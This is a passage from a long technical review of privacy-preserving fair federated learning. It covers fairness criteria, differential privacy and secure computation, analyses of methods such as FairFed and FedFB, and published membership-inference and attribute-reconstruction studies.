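# Privacy-preserving fair federated learning: how published methods protect training data, handle sensitive attributes and guarantee privacy

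## Federated training, group fairness and the kinds of privacy guarantee

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay with many separate parties, such as hospitals, banks or phones. Each party (a client) trains on its own records and sends the result to a coordinating party (the server), which combines the results into a shared model. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016, largely to protect privacy.

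A model satisfies group fairness when its rates of favourable or correct decisions are about the same for every group defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. Measuring or correcting those rates requires statistics that link predictions to the sensitive attribute across all the clients, and the clients would rather not disclose them. *PrivFairFL* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a conflict between federated learning and bias mitigation. Research on group fairness in federated learning is recent. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024), whose search runs to March 2025, found 48 articles, the earliest from 2020.

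Methods that aim at both fairness and privacy use differential privacy, secure computation, or both. These techniques provide different guarantees to different people, so two methods described as private may have little in common.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard training algorithm, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model parameters. Each chosen client k splits its nₖ records into small batches and, for each batch, moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the prediction error. After one or more passes over its data it returns its own version of the parameters, wₖ. The server then takes a weighted average,

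w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ,

where n is the number of records that the participating clients hold together. If one hospital with 600 records returns the value 1.0 for some parameter and another with 400 records returns 2.0, the new value is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 1.4. The server sends the new model out and the next round begins. The usual name for what a client sends back, whether parameters or gradients, is an update. Letting clients do more work between exchanges saves communication: McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a single synchronized gradient step per round.

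*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) compares two broad types of federation. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are institutions, typically 2 to 100 of them, which each hold many people's records and are almost always available. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other devices, possibly billions of them, which each hold one person's data. A given device will probably take part only once in a task, and 5 per cent or more of the devices in a round drop out. The distinction is loose, according to the interview study *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), and the best-known production systems are cross-device.

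This difference matters a great deal for fairness. A hospital treats both women and men, so it can compare its model's error rates for the two groups using only its own data. A phone usually belongs to one person, and so to one group, which leaves no second group for comparison. A method that requires every client to calculate its own fairness gap therefore cannot run on phones.

Keeping records on the client limits what data is sent, but it does not limit what a recipient can infer from the updates. When the features are word counts, for instance, a gradient can show exactly which words a user typed. Avent and colleagues conclude that the basic scheme offers "no formal guarantee of privacy". A formal guarantee would specify what an adversary can see and do, then prove a limit on what the adversary can learn that holds for any data.

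Federated learning is no longer defined by keeping data on clients' devices. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposed defining it by clients' control over which computations may use their data, wherever those computations run. Google has since put that idea into production for its Android keyboard, Gboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system: phones upload encrypted training data, and only programs on a public list can decrypt it, inside protected server hardware.

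### Three fairness criteria and one example

Let Y be the true outcome (1 for a qualified applicant), Ŷ the model's prediction (1 for acceptance) and S the sensitive attribute, with groups A and B. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = B).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to this criterion and proposed two others. Equal opportunity looks only at people who are in fact qualified and requires equal true positive rates:

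Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B).

Equalized odds adds the same demand for the unqualified, which makes the false positive rates equal as well:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Suppose a model has judged 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 400 | |
| Qualified | 300 | 100 | |
| True positives | 240 | 70 | |
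| False positives | 60 | 60 | |
| Positive rate | 300/600 = 0.50 | 130/400 = 0.325 | 0.175 |
| True positive rate | 240/300 = 0.80 | 70/100 = 0.70 | 0.10 |
| False positive rate | 60/300 = 0.20 | 60/300 = 0.20 | 0 |

The same predictions look quite unfair by demographic parity, somewhat unfair by equal opportunity and perfectly fair by false positive rate. The demographic parity result is largely due to the make-up of the groups. Half of group A is qualified but only a quarter of group B is, so a model that made no mistakes would have a parity gap of 0.25, larger than that of the flawed model in the table. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor where outcomes differ between groups. They also object that it permits a firm to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, provided the percentages match. Equalized odds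 always permits the perfect predictor, but it treats the recorded outcomes as correct, which is a weakness if past decisions have biased the records.

Equalized odds involves two gaps, and authors combine them into one number in different ways. In the example, the larger gap is 0.10 and the average is 0.05, so the same predictions look twice as fair in a paper that reports the average as in one that reports the maximum. *FairBalance* (2021) uses an "average odds difference" and treats equalized odds as achieved only when both this figure and the true positive rate gap are zero. The second condition is necessary because signed differences can cancel, as when +0.10 in one rate and −0.10 in the other average to zero.

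Pentyala and colleagues avoid cancellation by averaging absolute gaps, but their printed formula includes the true positive rate gap twice and omits the false positive rate gap. This is evidently a misprint, since they define the criterion by both rates in the text. As printed, the formula would give 0.10 for the example. Their formula for demographic parity also contradicts their text by dividing true positives, rather than all positive predictions, by group size. It would give 0.225, but the correct gap is 0.175. Fairness figures from different papers may not be comparable until one has checked the formula, and preferably the code.

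With two groups, two outcomes and two predictions, all three criteria can be calculated from eight counts (240 true positives in group A, 60 false negatives in group A, and so on), which determine every gap in the table. Demographic parity needs less information because it ignores the true outcomes. Much of the work on private fair learning concerns who can see counts like these, and how precisely.

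### Fairness across clients is a different matter

In federated learning, "fairness" often means fairness between clients rather than between groups. Federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more data, so the resulting model may serve clients with little data badly. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, call this the problem of client fairness. One remedy improves the result for the worst-off client, and another aims to make accuracy as uniform as possible across clients. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Linkage on Security, Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, also distinguish client-level from group-level fairness.

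The example shows that a model can satisfy client fairness without satisfying group fairness. If the 1,000 applicants are split between two hospitals so that each has half of group A, half of group B and half of the errors in each group, the model is right for 395 of 500 people at each hospital, an accuracy of 0.79. Client fairness is then perfect, but the true positive rate is still 0.10 lower for group B than for group A. Even if one client held all of group A and the other all of group B, their accuracies would be 0.80 and 0.775, a difference of only 0.025, compared with a gap of 0.175 in positive rates. A method that equalizes performance across clients therefore does not necessarily make the model fairer to women or to an ethnic minority.

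### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomized procedure can depend on any one unit of data. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one such unit. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The privacy budget ε sets the strength of the guarantee by limiting how much the presence of a unit can raise the probability of an output. The limit is a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a constraint. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for cases in which the limit does not hold.

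Methods usually achieve the guarantee by adding noise in proportion to the influence one unit can have. Adding or removing one person changes the count of qualified people in group B by at most 1, and noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric and sharply peaked) with scale 1/ε is enough to hide that change. With ε = 0.5, the published figure differs from a true count of 100 by 2 on average. The noise is just as large for a count of 5, where it matters much more, so small groups get the least accurate statistics.

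The unit protected by a privacy guarantee may be one record, all the data of one person, or a client's entire dataset, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes this choice as central to what the guarantee means. Avent and colleagues protect the whole client and observe that this is stronger than protecting each record, since one user may contribute many records. For example, under pure differential privacy (δ = 0) with ε = 0.5 per record, a patient with 20 records has only the much weaker guarantee of ε = 20 × 0.5 = 10 for all of them together. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, recommends protecting at least the whole user where possible. Pentyala and colleagues nonetheless protect single training examples in a method for phones, where a user may well supply many examples. Some methods protect only the sensitive attribute, which leaves the rest of the record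 without any guarantee.

Papers also differ in how they define neighbouring datasets. Some add or remove one unit, while others replace one unit with another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a budget of ε under the first convention can amount to 2ε under the second. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published guidance on evaluating such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

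### Who adds the noise

In central differential privacy, a trusted party collects the exact data or updates and adds noise before releasing anything. The guarantee protects people from those who see the release, but not from the trusted party. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had trained more than thirty Gboard language models this way, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. These guarantees depended on Google's server adding the noise honestly.

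Local differential privacy removes that assumption by having each client randomize its own data before sending it, but this makes the results less accurate. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to publish the total with ε = 1. A central curator adds noise once, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If all 1,000 people add noise of that size themselves, the error in the total has a standard deviation of about 45.

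Federated differential privacy lies in between and suits institutions. Under the definition in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026), each site s may see its own records in the clear, but whatever it sends out must be (εₛ, δₛ)-differentially private with respect to a change of one record at that site. The paper's "servers" are what most of the literature calls clients. If the same 1,000 people were spread over ten hospitals and each hospital added noise once, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of about 4.5. A patient has to trust only the hospital that already has their file. The definition does not hide a hospital's overall statistics, such as the share of its patients who belong to a minority.

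### Composition, post-processing and DP-SGD

Each further use of the same data weakens the privacy guarantee. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add, so 100 releases with ε = 0.1 each give a total of ε = 10. The advanced composition theorem lowers this total to about 5.9 if a δ of 10⁻⁵ is allowed. The values do not add across sites whose records belong to different people, because each person's data enter only one site's output. But training lasts for many rounds, so a paper that reports only the ε for one round has not given the guarantee for the whole training run.

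Computation on a released output, by contrast, causes no further privacy loss. If noisy counts are differentially private, so is anything calculated from them alone, such as a correction to the acceptance threshold for group B. This is called the post-processing property. But if a method combines the noisy counts with a model it trained on the same data without noise, the counts are still protected and the model is not.

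For the model itself the standard tool is DP-SGD, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced together with a tighter form of accounting. SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is ordinary training on random batches. DP-SGD changes each step in two places:

1. It computes the gradient gᵢ of each record separately and clips it to a maximum length C, replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). A gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth when C = 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
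2. It sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and divides by the batch size before updating the model.

Clipping limits the influence of each record so that a fixed amount of noise can hide it. A bookkeeping procedure called an accountant then totals the privacy loss over all steps. The model is often noticeably less accurate, and the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that results depend heavily on the clipping threshold, noise level, learning rate and batch size. A federated server can apply the same method to whole client updates instead of single gradients, which makes the client the unit of privacy.

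### Computing on data that nobody can read

Secure computation lets several parties obtain a result from their combined data without any of them, or the server, reading the others' inputs. Three of its techniques recur in fair federated learning.

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' values. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals hold 12, 7 and 20. The first and second agree on 50, the first and third on 31, and the second and third on 8. They send 12 + 50 + 31 = 93, 7 − 50 + 8 = −35 and 20 − 31 − 8 = −19. These messages look random, but they add up to 39, the true total. In practice the arithmetic wraps around a large number, so the size of a message reveals nothing about the value behind it. A server that secretly controls all but one of the clients can still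 subtract the values it knows from the sum to find the remaining client's value, and Daly and colleagues list defence against such fake participants as an open problem.

Secure multiparty computation can do more than add. Clients split each value into random shares and distribute them among several servers. In the three-server scheme that Pentyala and colleagues give as an example, a value x becomes three random numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃ that sum to x after wrapping around, and each server receives a different two of them. With numbers that wrap at 256, 70 might become 200, 31 and 95, since these sum to 326 and 326 − 256 = 70. No server can infer anything about x from its own two shares, but any two servers together can recover it. Servers can add shared values on their own but must exchange messages to multiply them, which makes complicated calculations slow. The privacy guarantee depends on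 an assumption about collusion between servers. Protocols differ in whether they need an honest majority and whether they can handle corrupt servers that deviate from the protocol.

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted values. If two clients encrypt 240 and 70, a server can produce an encryption of 310 without being able to read either number. Wang and colleagues list partial, somewhat and fully homomorphic schemes. Partial schemes support a single operation, such as addition, while fully homomorphic schemes support arbitrary calculations but require much more computation. Whoever holds the key to decrypt the result can also decrypt any individual contributions they obtain. Avent and colleagues therefore discuss splitting the key among the clients, or giving it to an outsider who does not collude with the server.

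An alternative to this cryptography is protected hardware, which Google now uses. In 2019 Avent and colleagues strongly advised against sending raw training examples to such hardware, arguing that gradients would expose less if it failed. The 2026 Gboard system still sends training data to it, in exchange for public verifiability and a smaller privacy budget. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known security limitations.

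### Inputs and outputs

Secure computation hides inputs from the parties doing the computing, while differential privacy limits what the output reveals to its recipients, so neither can replace the other.

Suppose three servers compute the eight counts of the example by flawless multiparty computation and publish them exactly. After one new applicant arrives, they publish again, and the only change is that true positives in group B have risen from 70 to 71. Anyone who knows who the applicant was now also knows that person's group, qualification and prediction. The protocol leaked nothing beyond the counts, but the exact counts were enough to reveal this information. Under central differential privacy, noise would have hidden the new applicant from the public, but the server that added it would have had every applicant's data.

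Secure computation and differential privacy can be combined to protect both the inputs and the released result. Pentyala and colleagues let their computing servers generate the Laplace noise inside the protocol, so that no one ever holds the exact counts and the servers jointly replace the trusted curator. In distributed differential privacy, each client adds a little noise before secure aggregation. If each of 1,000 clients adds a thousandth of the required variance, the noise protects each message only weakly, but the sum has the full amount. Practice has lagged behind. In the Android text selection deployment that Daly and colleagues describe, the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, and Google could only test for memorized data empirically. If anyone can read the exact total before the noise is added, the guarantee does not apply to that reader.

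A claim that a fair federated method "preserves privacy" thus means little until one can answer five questions about it:

- What does it protect: single records, the sensitive attribute alone, all of a person's data, or a client's whole dataset, and does the protection extend to the final model as well as to the fairness statistics?
- From whom: the server, other clients, colluding computing servers, or the eventual users of the model?
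- How does it use the sensitive attribute: does it need the attribute during training, at the moment of prediction, or both, and who handles the values?
- Which fairness criterion does it target, and by what formula does it report the gap?
- What supplies the guarantee: differential privacy with a budget that covers every release, secure computation under a stated assumption about collusion, both, or only the fact that raw data stayed where they were?

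## Fairness correction from shared group statistics, and what it reveals

Each client can apply a fairness method to its own data before sending an update, without sharing group statistics. This is often not enough, because a model can treat two groups alike at every client and still treat them very differently overall. Several methods therefore have clients report how the model performs on each group, and the server uses these reports to adjust training. The clients calculate them from the sensitive attribute, so the reports may reveal something about it or about the people in the data.

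### Local and global fairness

Suppose one model screens loan applicants at two banks.

| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 40 of 80 (0.50) | 10 of 20 (0.50) | 0 |
| Bank 2 | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 8 of 80 (0.10) | 0 |
| Both banks | 42 of 100 (0.42) | 18 of 100 (0.18) | 0.24 |

The model satisfies demographic parity exactly at each bank, but overall it accepts group A more than twice as often as group B, because most of group B applied to the bank where it accepts few people. Unfairness at individual banks can also cancel out. If each bank had equal numbers from both groups, and the model favoured group A by 0.2 at one and group B by 0.2 at the other, the overall gap would be zero. For a single shared model, fairness at every client guarantees overall fairness only if the groups are spread over the clients in the same proportions.

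Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021) proved a matching result for training in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*. When clients differ in their group make-up, federated averaging under local fairness constraints cannot bring the parity gap to zero for some data distributions, although training on the pooled data can. They also studied a scheme in which each client trains a fair model alone and the clients then average the models' predictions. This scheme can fail even if every client has the same share of each group, because a model that is fair on one client's applicants may be unfair on another's. In one example with two clients, no choice of local constraints brings the overall gap below about 0.21.

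Their experiments support this. On Adult, a standard set of US census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, plain federated averaging left a gap of 0.153 between the overall positive rate and that of the group furthest from it. Fair training at each of two clients before averaging lowered the gap only to 0.123, while fair training on the pooled data lowered it to 0.010.

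Overall fairness is not always the right goal, however. In *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021) consider hospitals that jointly train a model to predict COVID-19 deaths. Each hospital will use the model on its own patients, so the hospitals want it to be fair at each one. A model that is fair across all their patients combined can still be unfair at a particular hospital. A regulator overseeing lending across a whole country would have more reason to care about overall fairness.

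### One round of FairFed

*FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) keeps local debiasing but changes how the server averages the results. It can track equal opportunity or demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the fairness score is the disadvantaged group's true positive rate minus the advantaged group's, so a negative score means that the disadvantaged group does worse.

Before training starts, the server uses secure aggregation to find out what share of all records belongs to qualified people in each group, and it sends these totals to the clients. A round then has four steps:

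1. Each client k tests the current model on its own records and calculates its local score Fₖ.
2. It also calculates its contribution mₖ to the global score. This is the number of group B members it correctly accepts, divided by all qualified members of group B in the federation, minus the same fraction for group A.
3. It trains the model on its own data, with any debiasing method it likes.
4. The server adds up the contributions, which gives the global score F exactly. It then averages the clients' models with weights aₖ that depend on the distance Δₖ = |Fₖ − F|.

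The weight rule differs between versions of the paper. The 2021 preprint multiplies each client's usual weight by an exponential penalty,

aₖ ∝ (nₖ / n) · exp(−βΔₖ),

and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The version that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023 starts from the usual weights and adjusts them a little in each round,

aₖ ← aₖ − β(Δₖ − Δ̄),

where Δ̄ is the average distance over all clients. Both versions call β the "fairness budget". It sets the strength of the correction and has nothing to do with the privacy budget. The older rule is still in circulation: Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues, in *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework* (2025), cite the conference version but describe the exponential rule.

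The table works through one round with three banks and β = 1.

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Group A: accepted / qualified | 80/100 | 64/80 | 16/20 | 160/200 |
| Group B: accepted / qualified | 70/100 | 18/20 | 32/80 | 120/200 |
| Score (Fₖ, or F for all) | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Contribution mₖ | −0.05 | −0.23 | +0.08 | −0.20 |
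| Distance Δₖ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | mean 0.20 |
| Usual weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| New weight, additive rule | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| New weight, exponential rule | 0.540 | 0.265 | 0.195 | 1 |

For example, Bank 2's contribution is 18/200 − 64/200 = −0.23. It is negative even though group B does better than group A at that bank, because the bank has few qualified applicants from group B.

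Both rules give more weight to clients whose score is close to the global score, whether or not they are fair. Bank 2 is the only bank where group B does better, and it loses a third of its weight under the additive rule. Bank 3 has by far the largest gap and keeps its weight. Bendoukha and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that only clients with a fair model will take part in the average. The exponential penalty is also too mild to exclude any client at β = 1, since two scores can differ by at most 2 and exp(−2) is about 0.14.

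The additive rule has a different weakness, because its changes accumulate and the published version sets no lower limit on the weights. If the distances in the example stayed the same, Bank 2's weight would be zero after three rounds and −0.1 after four, so the server would then subtract Bank 2's model from the average.

Neither rule can detect the problem in the two-bank example, where every local score is zero. Every client is then equally far from the global score, so the weights do not change, and correction depends on the clients' own debiasing. More generally, Ezzeldin and colleagues found that FairFed did better than local debiasing with ordinary averaging only when at least 40 per cent of the clients debiased their own data.

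In their main experiments, they divided Adult among clients so that the groups were spread very unevenly. Federated averaging had an equal opportunity score of −0.174. FairFed with local reweighting brought it to −0.017, while accuracy fell only from 0.835 to 0.830. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by criminal defendants, the score went from −0.065 to 0.037 at best. These are improvements of 90 and 43 per cent, although the paper's text reports 93 and 50 per cent. The gain was smaller in a more natural test on census data with 51 clients (the US states and Puerto Rico), where the score went from −0.062 to −0.050. Local reweighting alone made it slightly worse, at −0.066.

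A client whose records all come from one group has no local fairness score, so the conference version uses the gap between the client's accuracy and the overall accuracy. In a test with two all-female and three all-male clients, this improved the equal opportunity score by 27 per cent over federated averaging. Each client held thousands of people's records, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would perform on phones.

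### What secure aggregation hides in FairFed

In the 2021 preprint, secure aggregation covers only the group totals at the start. In every round, the server receives each client's model, local score and contribution individually. The information behind the global score can be quite specific, although Ezzeldin and colleagues described it as "non-private". In the example, the server already has the total of 200 qualified members for each group, so it can calculate from m₂ = −0.23 that Bank 2 correctly accepted exactly 46 fewer people from group B than from group A.

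The conference version sends the contributions through secure aggregation, so the server learns only their sum. The rest of the additive rule also needs only sums: the average distance, the total weight and the weighted total of the models. A client that knows the global score and the average distance can calculate its own weight and multiply its model by that weight before secure aggregation begins. Bendoukha and colleagues argue that masking cannot support fairness weights, because the random masks no longer cancel once the server rescales the masked updates. Their objection applies only if the server, rather than each client, applies the weights.

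Even then, the server sees the group totals, the exact global score and average distance for every round, and every version of the global model. The clients also see the global score, so Banks 1 and 3 could work together to subtract their own contributions from it and find Bank 2's. FairFed adds no noise to these figures, so it has no differential privacy guarantee.

### FedFB, AgnosticFair and FCFL

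Zeng and colleagues' own method, FedFB, changes the training objective instead of the averaging. Along with its update, each client sends one number per group. The sum of a group's numbers across all clients measures how far its positive rate is from that of a reference group. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, with group A as the reference, the total for group B would be 0.325 − 0.50 = −0.175. The server then gives more weight to errors on qualified members of group B in the next rounds of training, so that the model accepts more of them. FedFB can also target equal opportunity, equalized odds or equal performance across clients by using other formulas for the reported number.

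The server needs only the sums, so secure aggregation suits FedFB. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers leak additional information, and they propose rounding each one to 10 bits. Rounding limits how much information is leaked but guarantees nothing about any individual. Ten bits give 1,024 values, or steps of about 0.001 for a rate between 0 and 1. One person in a group of 400 changes the group's rate by 0.0025, which is enough to change the rounded value. A comparison table by Bendoukha and colleagues credits FedFB with differential privacy, but FedFB doesn't add the noise that would provide it. Zeng and colleagues use "DP" for demographic parity, which may explain the mistake.

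FedFB reduced the gap on Adult to 0.028, with an accuracy of 0.804 against 0.829 for federated averaging. Averaging the predictions of locally fair models reduced the gap nearly as much, to 0.034, with a higher accuracy of 0.825. On COMPAS, local fair training followed by federated averaging had a smaller gap than FedFB (0.059 against 0.086). Ezzeldin and colleagues also ran FedFB in their test on unevenly divided Adult data, where it scored −0.019 on equal opportunity, almost the same as FairFed.

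*Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents AgnosticFair, a method for training models that will be used on a different population from the one in the training data. It treats training as a game in which an imaginary adversary reweights the training records to make the model's loss as large as possible, and the clients look for a model that still does well. The fairness constraint applies to the reweighted records and approximates demographic parity by limiting the covariance between the sensitive attribute and a record's distance from the model's decision boundary.

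AgnosticFair requires much more information from clients than FairFed or FedFB. Besides its model, each client uploads four sets of coefficients, which the server receives separately from each client. For a linear model, one set is in effect a weighted covariance between the sensitive attribute and every feature in that client's data. Another indicates how many of the client's records lie near each of a list of reference points, which the adversary uses to define its weights. Du and colleagues stress that clients do not disclose raw data, but in their experiments they took 200 reference points from the training data, and every client needs these points to calculate its coefficients. Between real institutions, this would share the feature values of up to 200 people with every client.

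FCFL, the method of Cui and colleagues, limits each client's fairness gap separately, using demographic parity or equal opportunity as the measure. Within those limits, it first minimizes the loss of the client with the highest loss. It then lowers the average loss without leaving any client worse off than after the first stage. To do this, it needs each client's loss and fairness gap, and the gradients of both. The gap and its gradient depend directly on the sensitive attribute. Because the limits are local, FCFL would accept the model in the two-bank example even with every limit set to zero.

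### Membership inference from a fairness score

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Attackers commonly train imitations of the target model, called shadow models, on data they control. They can then learn how such models respond to records that were in the training data and to records that weren't. What they learn applies better to the target when the shadow models imitate it more closely.

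Bendoukha and colleagues asked whether a disclosed fairness score helps the attacker build closer imitations of the target model. Their attacker could query the target and knew its score. They used a synthetic data generator with adjustable bias to train shadow models with different degrees of unfairness, then built 50 attack classifiers from them. On Adult, attack accuracy rose from about 0.50 to 0.63 when the shadow models' equal opportunity gap matched the target's. They call this an improvement of around 19 per cent, which does not fit their own figures, since the rise is 13 percentage points, or 26 per cent of the starting value. For demographic parity, they report an improvement of 15 per cent.

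With equal numbers of members and non-members, the baseline attack's accuracy of 0.50 is no better than guessing. The baseline seems to consist of classifiers whose shadow models matched the target poorly. A more informative baseline would be an attacker who ignores the score and uses the generator without any fairness adjustment. The generator would then roughly reproduce the bias of the original data, which may already be close to the bias of an ordinary model trained on that data. Bendoukha and colleagues do not report this case separately, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from knowing the score.

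The attacker in this experiment also had considerable resources, including a generator trained on the original Adult data. The generator could only make shadow models fairer than those data. The target was a single classifier, and a federation that releases scores in every round could be easier to attack. Average accuracy also does not show whether the attacker can identify a few people with near certainty or is only slightly better than chance for everyone. The result is a reason to treat fairness scores as sensitive, but it does not measure the leakage from FairFed.

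### Reconstructing the sensitive attribute

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, consider a different attack, which aims to recover the sensitive attribute of everyone in the training data. The attacker knows the model's predictions for these people and, for some fairness criteria, their true outcomes. The model does not use the attribute to make predictions. The attacker first guesses each person's attribute, perhaps from other data, then corrects the guesses using the knowledge that the model is fair.

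Suppose a model accepts 40 of 100 people, and the attacker's guesses about their sex imply that it accepted 10 of 50 women and 30 of 50 men. If the model is known to accept both groups at nearly the same rate, some of the guesses must be wrong. Ferry and colleagues search for the smallest change to the guesses, weighted by the attacker's confidence in each, that makes them consistent with the fairness claim. This correction made the reconstruction more accurate in tests with two fair training methods, four fairness criteria and three datasets. Keeping the fairness level secret did not prevent this, because the attacker could estimate that level.

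This is a problem for any fair model, federated or not, and it means that a public statement that a model complies with a fairness rule can help an attacker. Training that repeatedly releases fairness information is more exposed. Ferry and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a system in which one party trains the model and another holds the sensitive attributes. The first party sends a series of models, and the second says whether each one is fair. Each reply rules out some combinations of attributes, and together the replies can be enough to reconstruct the attributes.

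In each round, a FairFed server receives the exact global score, which is more precise than a yes or no answer. But it normally lacks the clients' records, and without them it cannot calculate the predictions that both attacks require. The risk is greater if the server, or someone working with it, already has the non-sensitive part of the data, as could happen when a company knows its customers' purchases and a partner holds their ethnicity.

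### Larger weights, greater exposure

The aggregation weights affect privacy. Bendoukha and colleagues trained a model on the data of two clients for 200 rounds, with fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1. They measured how strongly the model's confidence in its predictions correlated with whether a record came from the first client, the second or neither. The correlation was strong for the client with the 0.9 weight. The model responded to the other client's records almost as it did to records outside the training data.

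Bendoukha and colleagues conclude that a server that knows the weights could rank the clients by vulnerability and concentrate its attacks on the most exposed. Clients would also have less reason to improve their updates if a better update meant a larger weight and more exposure. The evidence is limited to correlations in one extreme case, since they did not run an attack on the two clients. In FairFed, the weights change from round to round and are usually less lopsided than in that case.

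Still, fairness weighting shifts exposure between clients. Federated averaging gives every record the same influence. In the three-bank example, Bank 1 holds half of the records, but the additive rule gives it a weight of 0.6. Each of its records therefore counts 20 per cent more than under federated averaging, while each record at Bank 2 counts a third less. Secure aggregation can hide the weights from the server and make it harder to choose a target, but it does not change how much the model has learned about Bank 1's customers. Bendoukha and colleagues propose an encrypted version of FairFed that hides both the scores and the weights.

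### When fairness training helps privacy

Training a model to be fair does not necessarily make its training data easier to attack. According to Bendoukha and colleagues, *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested three standard membership inference attacks on classifiers trained with and without fairness methods, and most of the attacks were significantly less accurate against the fair classifiers. Bendoukha and colleagues also report that *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (Kulynych and colleagues, 2021) found that fairness methods could reduce differences in vulnerability between groups. These differences matter because other studies have put the success of privacy attacks about 20 per cent higher for minority groups.

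Ferry and colleagues cite research that found fairness training increased privacy risk instead, so the effect probably depends on the fairness method and the attack. These studies are compatible with the attacks that use fairness scores. A fair model may respond more similarly to records inside and outside its training data, which makes membership harder to infer from its predictions alone. An attacker who also knows the model's fairness score has additional information, and withholding or blurring the score would remove that advantage without making the model less fair.

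## Hiding the sensitive attribute, or doing without it

The methods described so far assume that each client knows the sensitive attribute of everyone in its data and can calculate with it freely. Other methods restrict who knows the attribute or when they need it. There are four basic positions:

- The client uses the attribute openly on its own premises and sends out only results.
- The client or server has only a noisy version of the attribute, and only the person concerned knows the true value.
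- Training uses the attribute, but the finished model does not take it as an input, so people need not disclose it to get a decision.
- Nobody has recorded the attribute.

A method can leave the attribute out of prediction whether training uses it openly or in noisy form.

### Why the attribute may be missing

Papers on private fair learning often cite the law as the reason for hiding the sensitive attribute or doing without it. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, write that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts or prevents even the collection of racial data. Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2020), in *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning*, also describe the GDPR as preventing collection.

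Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing special categories of data, such as racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but lists ten exceptions. One is explicit consent, unless EU or national law rules it out for the purpose in question. Others cover substantial public interest and scientific research or statistics, where these have a basis in law. Sex, which many experiments in this field use as the sensitive attribute, is not a special category, and neither is age, so a bank that records them needs only an ordinary legal basis for processing personal data.

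Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exceptionally allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The ban on access by others is easier to meet in a federation where each client keeps its own attribute values than in a scheme that sends them to a third party. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them, so developers should check whether the 2024 wording is still current.

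Some rules forbid even asking for the sensitive attribute. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) gives the example of credit card companies, which are not allowed to ask applicants about their race but must still show that their decisions do not discriminate.

### Reweighting with noisy counts

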